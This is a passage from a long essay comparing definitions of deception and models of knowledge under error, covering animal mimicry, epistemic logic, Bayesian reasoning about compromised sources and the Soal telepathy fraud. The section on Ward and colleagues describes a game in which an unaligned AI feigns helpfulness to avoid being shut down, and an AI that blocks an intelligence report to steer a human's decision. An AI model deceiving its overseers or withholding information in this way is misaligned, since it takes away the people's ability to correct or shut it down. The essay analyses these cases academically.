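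Their definition gives an awkward result for fireflies. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose that on any night a *Photinus* male is equally likely to have a mate nearby, a predator, or neither. Once males have adapted to the mimicry, a flash rules out only "neither", so the probability of a predator rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which is closer to the truth if a predator sent the flash. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is then not deceptive, though it was deceptive when mimics were rare and a flash strongly suggested a mate. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether lies should stop being lies once everyone has allowed for them. In another paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis give a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

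The same problem affects the moth. By the 2019 definition, camouflage deceives the bird only if it sometimes fails. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tree trunks have a moth on them, and the bird has learned this proportion. If every moth is perfectly hidden, all the trunks look bare, so looking at one leaves the probability of a moth at 10% and doesn't mislead the bird. But if 20 of the moths are badly hidden, 980 trunks look bare and 80 of these have moths. Seeing a trunk that looks bare then lowers the probability to about 8%, which misleads the bird whenever a moth is there.

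### Ward's causal games

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, also avoid beliefs and intentions, because it is controversial whether AI systems have them. They represent a game as a diagram whose arrows show what affects what and what each player observes before acting. Each player has a policy, a rule for choosing actions given what the player observes. The policies are in equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own. In outline, a sender then has an incentive to deceive a target about some fact if three things are true:

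- The sender's choice of policy makes a difference to what the target does.
- It would make no difference if the target observed the fact.
- The target at least sometimes acts differently from how it would if it observed the fact.

Ward and colleagues' main example is a game between an AI and a human. The AI is equally likely to be aligned with the human's preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. The human gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or keeping an aligned one, and loses 1 otherwise. The AI gains or loses 1 depending on whether its behaviour fits its type, but gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it doesn't. In the equilibrium the paper examines, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. If the human could observe the AI's type, they would shut it down when it was unaligned,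 so the AI has an incentive to deceive.

Half the time, though, the AI is aligned and the human is right to leave it on. The definition still applies, because it applies to the AI's policy rather than to a single outcome. The intruder's policy of fixing the light would likewise be deceptive under this definition, even on nights when the door is shut.

Ward and colleagues prove that nobody can have an incentive to deceive a target about a fact the target observes before every decision. The definition compares the actual game with one in which the target observes the fact, and if the target already observes it, the two games are the same. To meet the definition, the sender's policy would then have to both affect and not affect what the target does, which is impossible.

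People can still be deceived about what is in front of their eyes, because the proof assumes that observations are correct. In these diagrams, "observing" a fact means that an arrow runs straight from the fact to the decision, with no eye, light or camera in between for anyone to interfere with. The guard has no such direct access to the door, so a proper diagram of the guardroom needs an extra box for what the light shows, with arrows into it from both the door and the intruder. The guard observes this box, so the proof rules out only deception about what the light shows.

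Even a guard who looked straight at the door would need an extra box, because somebody could put a painted screen in front of the door or tamper with the guard's eyes. The case of an AI assistant that altered its user's camera feed would need one too. Altered perception is a sign that the target was observing something other than the fact in question, so it is not a counterexample to the proof.

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a human commander will launch a nuclear strike if an enemy attack seems more likely than not. An intelligence report shows whether an attack is coming. An AI that wants to prevent any launch can block the report but cannot read it. If an attack already seems more likely than not, the AI lets the report through, because the human would launch without it. Otherwise the AI blocks the report, because it might prompt a launch. Ward and colleagues count the blocking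 as deception, but many philosophers would say that the AI only withheld information.

The definition also applies to honest people who make mistakes. Suppose a lookout wants exactly what the guard wants and sincerely reports whether the door looks shut, but is wrong on 5% of nights. The reports affect what the guard does, and would not if the guard could observe the door. On 5% of nights, the guard acts differently than they would if they could observe it. By this definition, the lookout therefore has an "incentive to deceive" the guard, even though their interests are the same. Martínez makes a similar objection to Skyrms in *Deception as Cooperation*, arguing that his definition counts some perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive.

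Ward and colleagues know that their definition is very broad. They distinguish a truthful agent, which signals the facts, from an honest one, which signals its own beliefs, and they base their definition on truthfulness. A broad definition is useful for proving that a system never deceives, because the proof will cover every kind of deception, but it is less useful for deciding whom to accuse of deception.

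### The logic of misdirection

Icard and Fervari (2024), in *Beyond the Spell*, use "observe" in almost the opposite way. They analyse the French Drop, a magic trick in which the magician seems to pass a coin from her left hand to her right but keeps it in her left. Their logic treats what is true, what each person observes and what each person believes separately. The audience can observe that the coin is in her right hand when it isn't. The only restriction is that nobody can observe both that something is so and that it is not so.

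In this logic, people can also be wrong about their own observations. Let o*ᵦ*r mean that spectator *b* observes that the coin is in the right hand. The principle B*ᵦ*o*ᵦ*r → o*ᵦ*r says that if *b* believes they observe this, then they do. Icard and Fervari reject it because, they argue, nobody could be misdirected if it held. That seems too strong. In the French Drop, the spectators do observe the coin in the right hand, in Icard and Fervari's sense, and they rightly believe that they do. They are wrong only about where the coin is. A spectator would be wrong about their own observation if, for example, they were looking at the magician's face but were sure afterwards that they had seen the coin change hands.

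The trick doesn't conflict with Ward's proof. As Ward uses "observe", the audience observes only what the magician's hands appear to do, not where the coin is. Icard and Fervari's usage is closer to the definition of an observation as what the senses indicate, so they can describe a false observation directly, without adding a box to a diagram.

Their logic treats words and gestures differently. An announcement is untruthful only if the speaker believes it is false, but it can still be true, as Ibbieta's lie was. An act of showing is bogus only if what the performer shows is false and the performer observes that it is false, and genuine only if it is true and the performer observes that it is true. The intruder who fixes the light without looking at the door meets neither definition on a night when the door is shut, so the logic has no category for a true reading from a rigged instrument.

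Icard and Fervari also distinguish simulation, which is presenting something false, from dissimulation, which is hiding something true, as in camouflage. Mary's reply was truthful, so it isn't simulation, but she kept quiet about the date, which would count as dissimulation.

### Verdicts on the five cases

The table shows which definitions count each case as deception. The definitions in *Algorithms of Deception!* and by Ward and colleagues apply to policies, or regular ways of behaving, so under them each case is one instance of someone following a policy.

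| Definition | Lie that is true | Misleading truth | Camouflage | Sincere mistake | Rigged light that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse decision (*Formalizing Deception*) | No | Yes | Yes, if the bird would otherwise have searched | Yes | No |
| Worse predictions over time (*Algorithms of Deception!*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if systematic | Yes |
| Intentionally caused false belief (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
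| Intended belief, true or false (O'Neill) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No: the intruder doesn't think the door is open |
| Attempt only (Firozabadi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Misleading signal that pays (Fallis and Lewis, 2019) | No | Yes | Only if it sometimes fails | Only if the benefit explains it | No |
| Causal game (Ward and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logic of misdirection (Icard and Fervari) | Yes | Only as hiding | Yes, as hiding | No | No |

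In the "sincere mistake" column, Fallis and Lewis's definition normally excludes the estate agent, because an honest error is an accident. But an agent might keep failing to check sellers' claims because the unchecked claims help to sell flats. The errors would still be sincere, but they would persist because they benefit the agent. They would therefore count as deception under the definition, and that result is not obviously wrong.

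A definition can conflate "false" and "deceived" in two ways. It can count something as deception only if it takes the victim further from the truth, which excludes Ibbieta's lie and the rigged light. The traditional definition, Fallis and Lewis's 2019 definition and *Formalizing Deception* all do this. Or it can count honest errors as deception, as *Formalizing Deception* and Ward's definition do. *Algorithms of Deception!* also does this when the errors are systematic.

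O'Neill's definition avoids both problems but doesn't count the rigged light as deception, because the intruder has no opinion about the door. The logic of misdirection avoids both problems for statements but not for instruments. The loosest version from Firozabadi and colleagues does best, since it counts Ibbieta and the intruder as deceivers but not the honest estate agent.

This definition has trouble with the moth, which isn't attempting anything. We can fix this with Fallis and Lewis's idea that deception is not accidental, because something explains why the misleading process exists. The intruder's process exists because the intruder planned it, and the moth's exists because birds overlooked the moth's ancestors. But we should apply this test to the process rather than to each signal, or we will again exclude cases where the victim ends up with the truth. The moth has its colouring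 because it misleads birds, even when a particular bird has already correctly decided that there is a moth on the trunk.

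## A model of a noisy instrument

Most of the lucky true beliefs discussed so far required a liar, a broken clock or a district full of fake barns. Williamson (2013), in *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic*, argues that ordinary error is enough to separate justified true belief from knowledge. He uses a small mathematical model instead of a story, so the argument isn't meant to depend on intuitions about cases like Smith's coins.

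### Real and apparent values

Each possible situation, or "world", in the model is a pair (*e*, *f*), where *e* is the real value of some quantity and *f* is its apparent value. For Williamson, the apparent value is how warm it seems to somebody, but it could also be a reading on a gauge. World *B* is accessible from world *A* if, for all the observer knows in *A*, they could be in *B*. The observer knows something in *A* if it is true in every world accessible from *A*.

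Cohen and Comesaña give Williamson's exact rule. The world (*e*\*, *f*\*) is accessible from (*e*, *f*) if and only if:

*f*\* = *f* and |*e*\* − *f*\*| ≤ |*e* − *f*| + *c*

The first part means that the observer knows what the gauge shows. The second means that they can't rule out an error as large as the actual one plus a fixed margin, *c*. The observer believes whatever they would know if the gauge were exactly right, so their beliefs depend only on the reading. Williamson counts these beliefs as justified in the sense required for Gettier's argument.

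Suppose Irene's greenhouse gauge shows 20°C and the margin is 2. If the temperature is 20, she knows that it is between 18 and 22. If it is 21, she still believes this, and she is right. But the gauge is off by 1, so she can't rule out errors of up to 3, and knows only that the temperature is between 17 and 23. Her belief that it is between 18 and 22 is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge, because for all she knows the temperature is 17.5.

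Nothing unusual has happened to Irene, and she hasn't relied on any falsehood, so her case resembles Henry's among the fake barns. The model also produces cases like Gettier's. If the gauge shows 20 when the temperature is 30, Irene falsely believes that it is between 18 and 22. From this she can deduce the true claim that it is either between 18 and 22 or exactly 30. But she doesn't know this, because she can't rule out any temperature from 8 to 32.

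When the temperature is 30, Irene can't rule out that it is 20. But when it is 20 and the gauge is right, she can rule out 30. Williamson thinks that sceptics overlook this asymmetry. Someone with a bad reading can't tell that it is bad, but it doesn't follow that someone with a good reading can't tell that it is good.

### Does a small error cost knowledge?

Nagel (2012), in *Motivating Williamson's Model Gettier Cases*, names the model's two main assumptions, Modesty and Distance. Modesty says that even an exactly correct appearance doesn't let the observer know the exact value. Distance says that, for a given appearance, the observer knows less the further the real value is from the apparent value. Williamson calls Distance a natural idealisation, not a law without exceptions.

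One argument for something like Distance assumes that any reading could occur at any temperature. In some world, the gauge shows 20 when the temperature is 500. Irene doesn't know in that world that the temperature is below 100, because it isn't. If her knowledge depended only on the reading, she could never learn from a reading of 20 that the temperature was below 100, or anything else informative about it. So if she knows anything informative about the temperature, she must know less in some worlds than in others with the same reading.

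This argument shows that a large enough error must deprive Irene of some knowledge, but not that an error of one degree does. Nagel suggests that the idea that knowledge has to be safe could support Distance. If it is 10°C and seems to be 10, the judgement that it is between 5 and 15 would still be true if the temperature changed slightly. If it is 10 but seems to be 14, the corresponding judgement is that it is between 9 and 19, which is also true but would be false if the temperature fell by slightly more than one degree.

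Nagel then describes someone who doesn't face that danger, because his sense of temperature is never wrong by more than 5°C and he knows this. When it is 10.1°C and seems to be 15.1°C, he believes that it is between 10.1°C and 20.1°C, and he is only just right. If it had been 10°C, it couldn't have seemed to be 15.1°C, and he would have formed a different belief, so he could not easily have been wrong. What he knows stays the same right up to the edge of his margin, so Distance is false of him.

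Irene would be in the same position if she knew that her gauge was never off by more than 2 degrees. *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge* (2020) raises a related objection to Williamson's margin-for-error arguments: scientists measure their experimental error. But they usually measure the spread of the errors, not a limit on their size. If a gauge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, about 1 reading in 20 is off by more than 2 degrees, and an error of any size is possible. Knowing the standard deviation isn't the same as knowing that the temperature is within 2 degrees of today's reading.

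Nagel doubts that ordinary perception gives us a known limit either. We judge temperature better by touching something with a palm than by brushing it with an elbow, and we notice the difference because a poor impression is harder to process and makes us less confident. But our confidence can mislead us, as when someone sees a barn clearly in a place where they are likely to be wrong about barns. Nagel therefore thinks the model suits people with a real but imperfect sense of their own limits, which seems to describe most of us.

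The model is also about what an observer learns from one inexact observation. In *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, Michael Cohen (2023) argues that margin-for-error principles describe only what the observer learns this way, not everything the observer knows. If Irene knows that a heater keeps the greenhouse above 18, she can rule out 17.5 whatever the gauge shows.

### A rival model

Cohen and Comesaña think that an error within the margin shouldn't stop you from knowing. In their example, it feels like 70 degrees outside, and the margin is 5, so you tell a friend that it is at least 65. A thermometer then shows 69. On Williamson's rule, you didn't know that it was at least 65, because you couldn't rule out 64. But you had already allowed for an error of up to 5 degrees, and you were off by only one.

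On Cohen and Comesaña's alternative rule, Irene knows that the temperature is between 18 and 22 whenever it is. If it is outside that range, the range she can't rule out extends just far enough to include the actual temperature. At 30, for example, she can't rule out anything from 18 to 30, so she still doesn't know that the temperature is either between 18 and 22 or exactly 30, since for all she knows it is 25. This model still allows cases like Gettier's own but not fake-barn cases. Cohen and Comesaña count that as an advantage because they, like many others, find fake-barn cases less convincing.

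Their rule also lets people know that they know things, which Williamson's model can prevent. In his model, when the temperature is 20 and the gauge is right, Irene knows that it is between 18 and 22. But she can't rule out that it is 21, and if it were, she wouldn't know that it is in this range. So she neither knows nor believes that she knows it. She could know that "it is between 18 and 22, and I don't believe I know that", which would be very strange to say.

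Williamson replied that a person can be entitled to make a statement that sounds bad. He compared the case to an officer who orders soldiers to stand to attention and adds that he doesn't believe he has the authority. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, answer that the comparison relies on Williamson's theory that people should assert only what they know. The statement sounds just as odd when said by people who have no theory of assertion.

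Williamson's main objection is that the rival model allows what he calls cliff-edge knowledge. If the gauge shows 20 and the temperature is exactly 18, Irene knows that it is at least 18, so she can rule out 17.99. It seems absurd that she could rule out a value so close to the real one with such a rough gauge. Her knowledge also seems to depend on the gauge's error, because if it had correctly shown 18, she would have known only that the temperature was between 16 and 20.

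In *Margins and Errors*, Weatherson calls Williamson's argument great. Cohen and Comesaña report that he also proposes that we can't learn anything about a quantity from a poor measurement that we couldn't learn from the best one. This principle would rule out Irene's cliff-edge knowledge.

Cohen and Comesaña reply with a thermometer that displays only a range, such as 58 to 62. The temperature is always within that range and is no more likely to be in the middle than at the ends. If the temperature is 58, a reader can surely know that it isn't 57, and no other display would have been more accurate. They add that Williamson's model has its own odd result. When the greenhouse is at exactly 20, Irene can rule out 17.9995. If it warms by a thousandth of a degree and the reading stays the same, she can no longer rule that out.

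The thermometer example is a good defence of cliff-edge knowledge within the margin, but the rival model also allows such knowledge for much larger errors. On that model, if the gauge shows 20 and the temperature is 30, Irene knows that it is no higher than 30. Nothing about her gauge or her grounds explains how she could rule out 30.01. Giving her some leeway above 30 would solve this, but then she would no longer always know what she knows. It seems best to follow Cohen and Comesaña for errors within a margin that the observer knows, and Williamson for larger ones. Irene would then suddenly lose knowledge at the edge of the margin, but that is where her belief becomes false.

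### Keeping the old definition

In 2015 Williamson generalized the argument to cover looser kinds of justification, under which a person can be justified in each of several beliefs without being justified in believing them all together.

Someone who still thinks that knowledge is justified true belief can reject Williamson's accessibility rule and choose one that produces no Gettier cases. Under that rule, Irene must know every truth she justifiably believes, so the only worlds she can't rule out are those that fit her justified beliefs, plus the actual world. The table compares the three rules when the gauge shows 20 and Irene believes that the temperature is between 18 and 22.

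| Real temperature | What she can't rule out: Williamson | Cohen and Comesaña | Knowledge as justified true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 22 |
| 21 | 17 to 23 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 22 |
| 22 | 16 to 24 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 22 |
| 23 | 15 to 25 | 18 to 23 | 18 to 22, or exactly 23 |
| 30 | 8 to 32 | 18 to 30 | 18 to 22, or exactly 30 |

The last column is consistent, so the mathematics alone can't refute the old definition. But it implies that when the temperature is 30, Irene can rule out 29 and 31 but not 30, although she can't tell from the gauge that 30 is special. Anyone who accepts this should also accept that Smith knew that either Jones owned a Ford or Brown was in Barcelona. Most people reject that because of their judgement about the case. We need such judgements to choose between the rules, so Williamson's model doesn't replace them. His 2015 paper recommends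 using thought experiments and formal methods together and looking for results on which they agree, which is a more modest and plausible aim.

### Learning from an observation without believing it

Irene always believes that the temperature is close to what the gauge shows. A more cautious observer might disbelieve a reading altogether and still learn something from it. AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, doesn't allow for this, because its "success postulate" requires people to believe whatever they revise by. An observer who revises by each observation in turn will always believe the latest one, even if it contradicts a hundred earlier ones.

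*Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, 1998) proposes treating "the observer observes *p*" and "*p* is true" as separate events. If we learn that *p* is true, its probability becomes 1, but if we learn only that somebody has observed *p*, its probability depends on how likely *p* was beforehand and how reliable such observations are. The paper uses rough ranks of plausibility instead of exact probabilities, but the reasoning is the same.

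In one example, a market researcher sends the same person several questionnaires asking about salary. The researcher thinks the person earns $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, and expects exaggeration. The most plausible patterns are an exaggeration of $20,000 every time, or one that starts at $10,000 and grows by $10,000 with each questionnaire. The first answer is $60,000. The researcher doesn't believe it, but concludes from it that the salary is $40,000 or $50,000. The second answer is $70,000, which fits only a salary of $50,000 with a growing exaggeration, so the researcher concludes that the salary is $50,000.

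If the salary is $50,000, the researcher has reached the truth from two false observations. The researcher didn't rely on the kind of luck that helped Smith, but expected the answers to be false and allowed for it. A false observation can be good evidence for a true belief, as long as the observer knows how such observations go wrong.

Boutilier and colleagues also show that repeating an observation can make it less believable. Suppose that out of 1,000 people who earn $100,000, 990 leave the question blank, 8 answer correctly and 2 say $90,000. Out of 1,000 who earn $90,000, 620 leave it blank, 300 answer correctly and 80 say $100,000. In both groups, true answers are more common than false ones. But if the groups are the same size, someone who says $100,000 is ten times as likely to earn $90,000 as $100,000. If the same person says it three times, and the answers are independent, the ratio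 rises to a thousand to one.

Evidence for a claim therefore has to be more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Observers' reports can fail this condition even if they are usually right. Boutilier and colleagues call observations credible if they meet a version of the condition, and prove that repeating a credible observation enough times will convince any observer who could be convinced of it. To recover the success postulate, they have to assume that false observations are impossible.

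### Information without knowledge

We can also count the bits that a gauge delivers, as with the four-sensor eye. This count, called mutual information, measures how much the readings reduce our uncertainty about the world.

Flint (2021) argues in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* that sharing information with the world is not enough for having knowledge of it. If it were, almost everything would have a great deal of knowledge. For example, light that reaches a rock from its surroundings alters electrons in its surface, leaving a detailed physical record of what is around it. Counting only digital information doesn't help much, since a video camera that never stops recording would then count as knowing more than a person. We also can't require that something act on the information, because a ship's crew who map a coastline and then sink with the map surely gained some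 knowledge first.

Flint wants a definition that would let someone inspect a robot vacuum cleaner and find out whether it has a sophisticated model of human psychology, even if it never acts on that model. Finding only a few videos of people in its memory would be less worrying. One commenter replies that the rock does contain knowledge, and that what matters is whether anybody could easily use it. But then "knowledge" means little more than "information", and we still need a word for what the mapmakers have and the rock lacks.

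Mutual information also does not depend on whether a reading is true. A gauge that always reads exactly 10 degrees too high provides as many bits as a perfect one, though every reading is false. And because mutual information is an average over possible cases, it is a property of the gauge and not of today's reading, so it is the same whether Irene's gauge is exactly right today or off by one.

Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, suggests measuring the knowledge in a single record by how much it shortens the description of the thing it records. By this measure, a map with a randomly placed dot contains knowledge if the dot happens to mark the right place. Thompson welcomes this, because we could then judge whether an inscription on a rock from space contains knowledge without knowing what produced it. But a clock that stopped at 9:12 would also contain knowledge of the time at 9:12. As an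 alternative, Thompson suggests averaging over many cases, which excludes the lucky dot but no longer tells us about a single record.

### When the error is deliberate

Williamson's rule accounts for the size of an error but not its cause. Suppose somebody has jammed Irene's gauge at 20 and the greenhouse happens to be at 20. The error is zero, so the model gives her as much knowledge as a perfect reading would, even though the gauge would have shown 20 in a frost. We could add the state of the gauge to each world and say that when it is jammed, Irene can't rule out any temperature. But then her knowledge would depend on the process behind the reading as well as the gap between appearance and reality.

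That problem arises for an accidental jam as well. Deliberate error adds another, because a saboteur can choose the size and direction of the error. Suppose Irene opens the vents whenever the gauge shows more than 22. A saboteur can keep them shut at 23 degrees by lowering the reading by only 1 degree, which counts as a mild error in the model. Random errors of that size would make her open the vents too early about as often as too late, but the saboteur's errors all keep them shut.

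Boutilier and colleagues' simpler systems also assume that the chance of an observation depends only on the state of the world, and not on the time or on earlier observations, so the order of the observations makes no difference. A saboteur can break this assumption. If the intruder waits until after the guard's ten o'clock test, a reading of "shut" at five to ten is much stronger evidence than the same reading at ten past. Their general framework can represent this, because it ranks whole histories of observations, but the guard would have to think of the intruder's plan before ranking them.

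Averaging repeated readings reduces random error. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. But if a saboteur also lowers every reading by 1 degree, the average will still be about 1 degree too low, and Irene will have more confidence in it than in any single reading.

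## Drawing conclusions from a source that may be deceptive

Irene is confident in the wrong temperature because a saboteur has shifted her hundred readings and she treats each one as independent evidence. If she had allowed for a saboteur from the start, the same readings would have changed her beliefs less. She could calculate how much less with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

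*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) states that after learning some evidence, a person should give a hypothesis the probability they previously gave it on the assumption of that evidence. This rule is easier to use with odds. We multiply the odds before the evidence by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A witness who is right nine times in ten is nine times as likely to report something when it is true as when it is false, so one report turns even odds into 9 to 1.

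### The captured spy

Suppose a general wants to send tanks over a bridge behind enemy lines. To begin with, she thinks the bridge is as likely to hold as to collapse. Her spy inspects it every night and sends a verdict of "yes" or "no", which is right with probability *r* = 0.9, independently of the other nights. But there is a probability *d* = 0.01 that the enemy has captured the spy and dictates "yes" every night, whatever state the bridge is in. After *n* messages, all of them "yes", the odds that the bridge will hold are:

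[(1 − *d*)*r*ⁿ + *d*] / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ + *d*]

The top line is the probability of *n* yeses if the bridge is sound, and the bottom line is the probability of *n* yeses if the bridge is weak. To see what happens as *n* grows, imagine 10,000 sound bridges and 10,000 weak ones, each with its own spy. The enemy has captured 100 of the spies in each group. The table shows how many spies have said "yes" every time.

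| Messages so far | Sound bridges | Weak bridges | Odds that the bridge will hold | Chance that the spy is captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,910 free, 100 captured | 990 free, 100 captured | 8 to 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7,217 free, 100 captured | 10 free, 100 captured | 67 to 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 3,452 free, 100 captured | 0 free, 100 captured | 36 to 1 | 5% |
| 30 | 420 free, 100 captured | 0 free, 100 captured | 5 to 1 | 32% |

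Agreement helps at first because it rules out free spies who are wrong about a weak bridge. After three messages only about 10 of them are left, and captured spies account for nearly all the remaining false reports. More agreement can't rule out the captured spies, but it keeps ruling out free spies at sound bridges, because a spy who errs one night in ten will seldom go thirty nights without a mistake. The odds that the bridge is sound therefore peak at three messages, and after thirty they are lower than after one.

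Further "yes" messages move the odds that the bridge will hold back towards even, where the general started, as she becomes sure that the enemy is dictating. The odds never fall below even, because this enemy says "yes" whether the bridge is strong or weak. An enemy who always lied would dictate "yes" only for weak bridges. In that case, from the 44th "yes" in a row onwards, she should think the bridge will probably collapse.

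A mistake by the spy would reassure the general, because in the original example only a free spy ever says "no". Three yeses and one "no" give odds of 9² = 81 to 1, which is better than any number of unanimous messages can achieve. But enemy officers who know how often the spy errs can dictate a "no" about one night in ten, and then she can't detect the deception from excessive agreement. Her odds climb towards 1/*d*, or 100 to 1, and stay there. This limit comes from her initial doubt about the spy, so it applies however careful the enemy is.

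If she had no such doubt, her odds would be 729 to 1 after three yeses and about 3.5 billion to 1 after ten. If the spy had been captured and the bridge were weak, she would be approaching certainty in a falsehood. Gong and colleagues call such credences "deceptive", whether or not anybody has deceived the person who holds them, and point out that being certain of a falsehood feels the same as being certain of a truth.

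Bayesians often cite a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1953. He proved that a person's probabilities will converge on the truth as evidence accumulates, with probability 1 according to that person's own initial beliefs. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to someone who has wrongly ruled out the spy's capture. It also covers only hypotheses that an endless run of observations would settle. An endless run of yeses from the spy would settle whether the enemy has captured the spy, but not whether the bridge will hold.

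### Pots, identity parades and judges

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same rise and fall in confidence in several settings that need not involve deception. In the simplest example, archaeologists dig up a Roman pot in Britain and want to know whether it was made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of the pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If repeated tests of the pot are all positive, confidence that it is British peaks at about 95% after five tests, then falls back towards 50%.

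In the pot example, the evidence stops accumulating because the test results for a treated pot don't depend on its origin. If they depended on it even slightly, confidence would fall for a while as treatment became the more likely explanation, but after enough tests it would rise again towards certainty. A very unreliable process can still lead to the truth eventually, as long as its results depend on the truth at all. The captured spy's messages don't, and neither does the guardroom light when the intruder has fixed it.

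Gunn and colleagues' main example is the identity parade. They use an earlier experiment's estimates that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. They then assume that 1% of parades are so biased that witnesses pick him out 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. The bias could come from police steering the witnesses, or simply from the suspect being the only tall man in the line. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, and more unanimous witnesses lower it. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

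These figures assume that a biased parade affects every witness. If the police ran some parades properly and others badly, additional witnesses would be worth more. The 1% is a guess, and Gunn and colleagues suspect the real rate is higher.

Gunn and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, needed at least 13 votes to condemn a defendant, but the Talmud says that it acquitted anyone whom all the judges found guilty. The rule makes sense if unanimity suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial. Gunn and colleagues admit that judges who talk to each other don't reach independent verdicts, so the paper's exact curves are unlikely to be right. The rule protects better against a shared mistake than against a plot, since conspirators who knew the rule would have one judge vote to acquit.

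Even a very small failure rate matters when the rest of the process is nearly perfect. Cryptographic software often needs prime numbers, and one common test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. If the errors are independent, 64 rounds of the test reduce the chance of accepting a non-prime to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that if the program stays in ordinary memory for a month, a stray error has about a 2.6 in 10 trillion chance of flipping a particular bit and making the test accept everything. After about 21 rounds, this fault is more likely than the test's own errors to let a non-prime through, so further rounds add almost no reliability.

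### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied Bayes' rule to a real case of suspected deceit in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory*. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, tested whether Gloria Stewart could tell by telepathy which of five cards was the target. By guessing at random, she would be right on average about 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal reported 9,410 correct guesses, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that average.

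Jaynes first compares chance with the hypothesis that Mrs Stewart was a weak telepath who guessed right 25.36% of the time. The reported score is roughly 10¹³⁶ times as likely under the telepathy hypothesis as under chance. If these were the only possibilities, even a firm sceptic would have to accept that she was telepathic.

Somebody may also have kept poor records, left out Mrs Stewart's bad days, or made the whole thing up. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether deliberate or accidental, because they have the same effect on the calculation. Each could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, so we can't tell from the score which of them happened.

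Jaynes puts the prior probability of telepathy at about 1 in 10 billion. Suppose a reader agrees and gives deception a probability of 1 in 1,000.

| Hypothesis | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99.9% | Practically zero |
| Deception | 1 in 1,000 | 99.99999% |
| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The report all but rules out chance, so nearly all the probability is now split between deception and telepathy, in their original ratio of 10 million to 1. A cheat could have aimed for any score, but even if that made the reported score a thousand times less likely under deception than under telepathy, deception would still be favored by 10,000 to 1.

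In the table, Soal's results make telepathy a thousand times more probable than it was, so Jaynes slightly overstates the case when he says that sensational evidence of this kind has the opposite effect to the one intended. Telepathy still can't overtake deception, however many guesses Soal reports. By the same rule, a reader who initially thought telepathy more likely than deception would end up convinced of telepathy.

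The sceptical reader's reasoning is sound but, as Jaynes accepts, it would lead to the same conclusion if Mrs Stewart really were telepathic and Soal were honest. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, and changed their minds only after the fall at L'Aigle in 1803, which left fragments that scientists could study. When Jaynes and a colleague announced a method for analysing signals that was orders of magnitude better than the old one, nobody believed them until they gave away the software and let doubters try it on their own data. In both cases, the evidence that persuaded people was much harder to fake than another report.

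### What Soal had done

The sceptics were right about Soal. Critics had already published evidence against Soal when Jaynes wrote, so Jaynes's scepticism doesn't count as a successful prediction, but the strongest evidence about Mrs Stewart's own records came later.

The first evidence concerned Basil Shackleton, another of Soal's subjects. A participant named Mrs Albert reported seeing Soal change ones into fours and fives on the record sheets (Scott, 1988, *S.G. Soal*). In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical traces of the same changes in three of the 40 sittings, including the one she had attended. In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick showed that Soal's supposedly random lists of targets repeated long runs of digits. Some of the repeated runs had extra digits inserted, and nearly all the extra digits matched Shackleton's guesses. *The ESP Experiments of Soal* reports that the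 scores fall to chance without them.

Markwick and the psychical researcher Donald West began examining Mrs Stewart's records in 2000. West's Psi Encyclopedia article, *Samuel George Soal*, says that most of the surviving score sheets were altered copies. Some carried crude imitations of witnesses' signatures, and on others Soal had begun to write a date in the 1950s and corrected it to the 1940s. On the few originals, some digits that produced hits differed from their neighbours in ink or alignment. Markwick thinks that Soal left gaps or faint digits in his lists and filled them in during the sessions, once he could see the guesses. West regards Mrs Stewart as a victim of Soal's manipulation, whereas Jaynes had joked that she might have been using a little mirror.

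Soal's motive is less clear. The Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal* mentions Markwick's speculation that Soal was trying to convince people of something he believed. If so, and if telepathy had been real, his readers would have been like the person who finds the hoaxer's lava and correctly concludes that the mountain once erupted.

### Two inspectors

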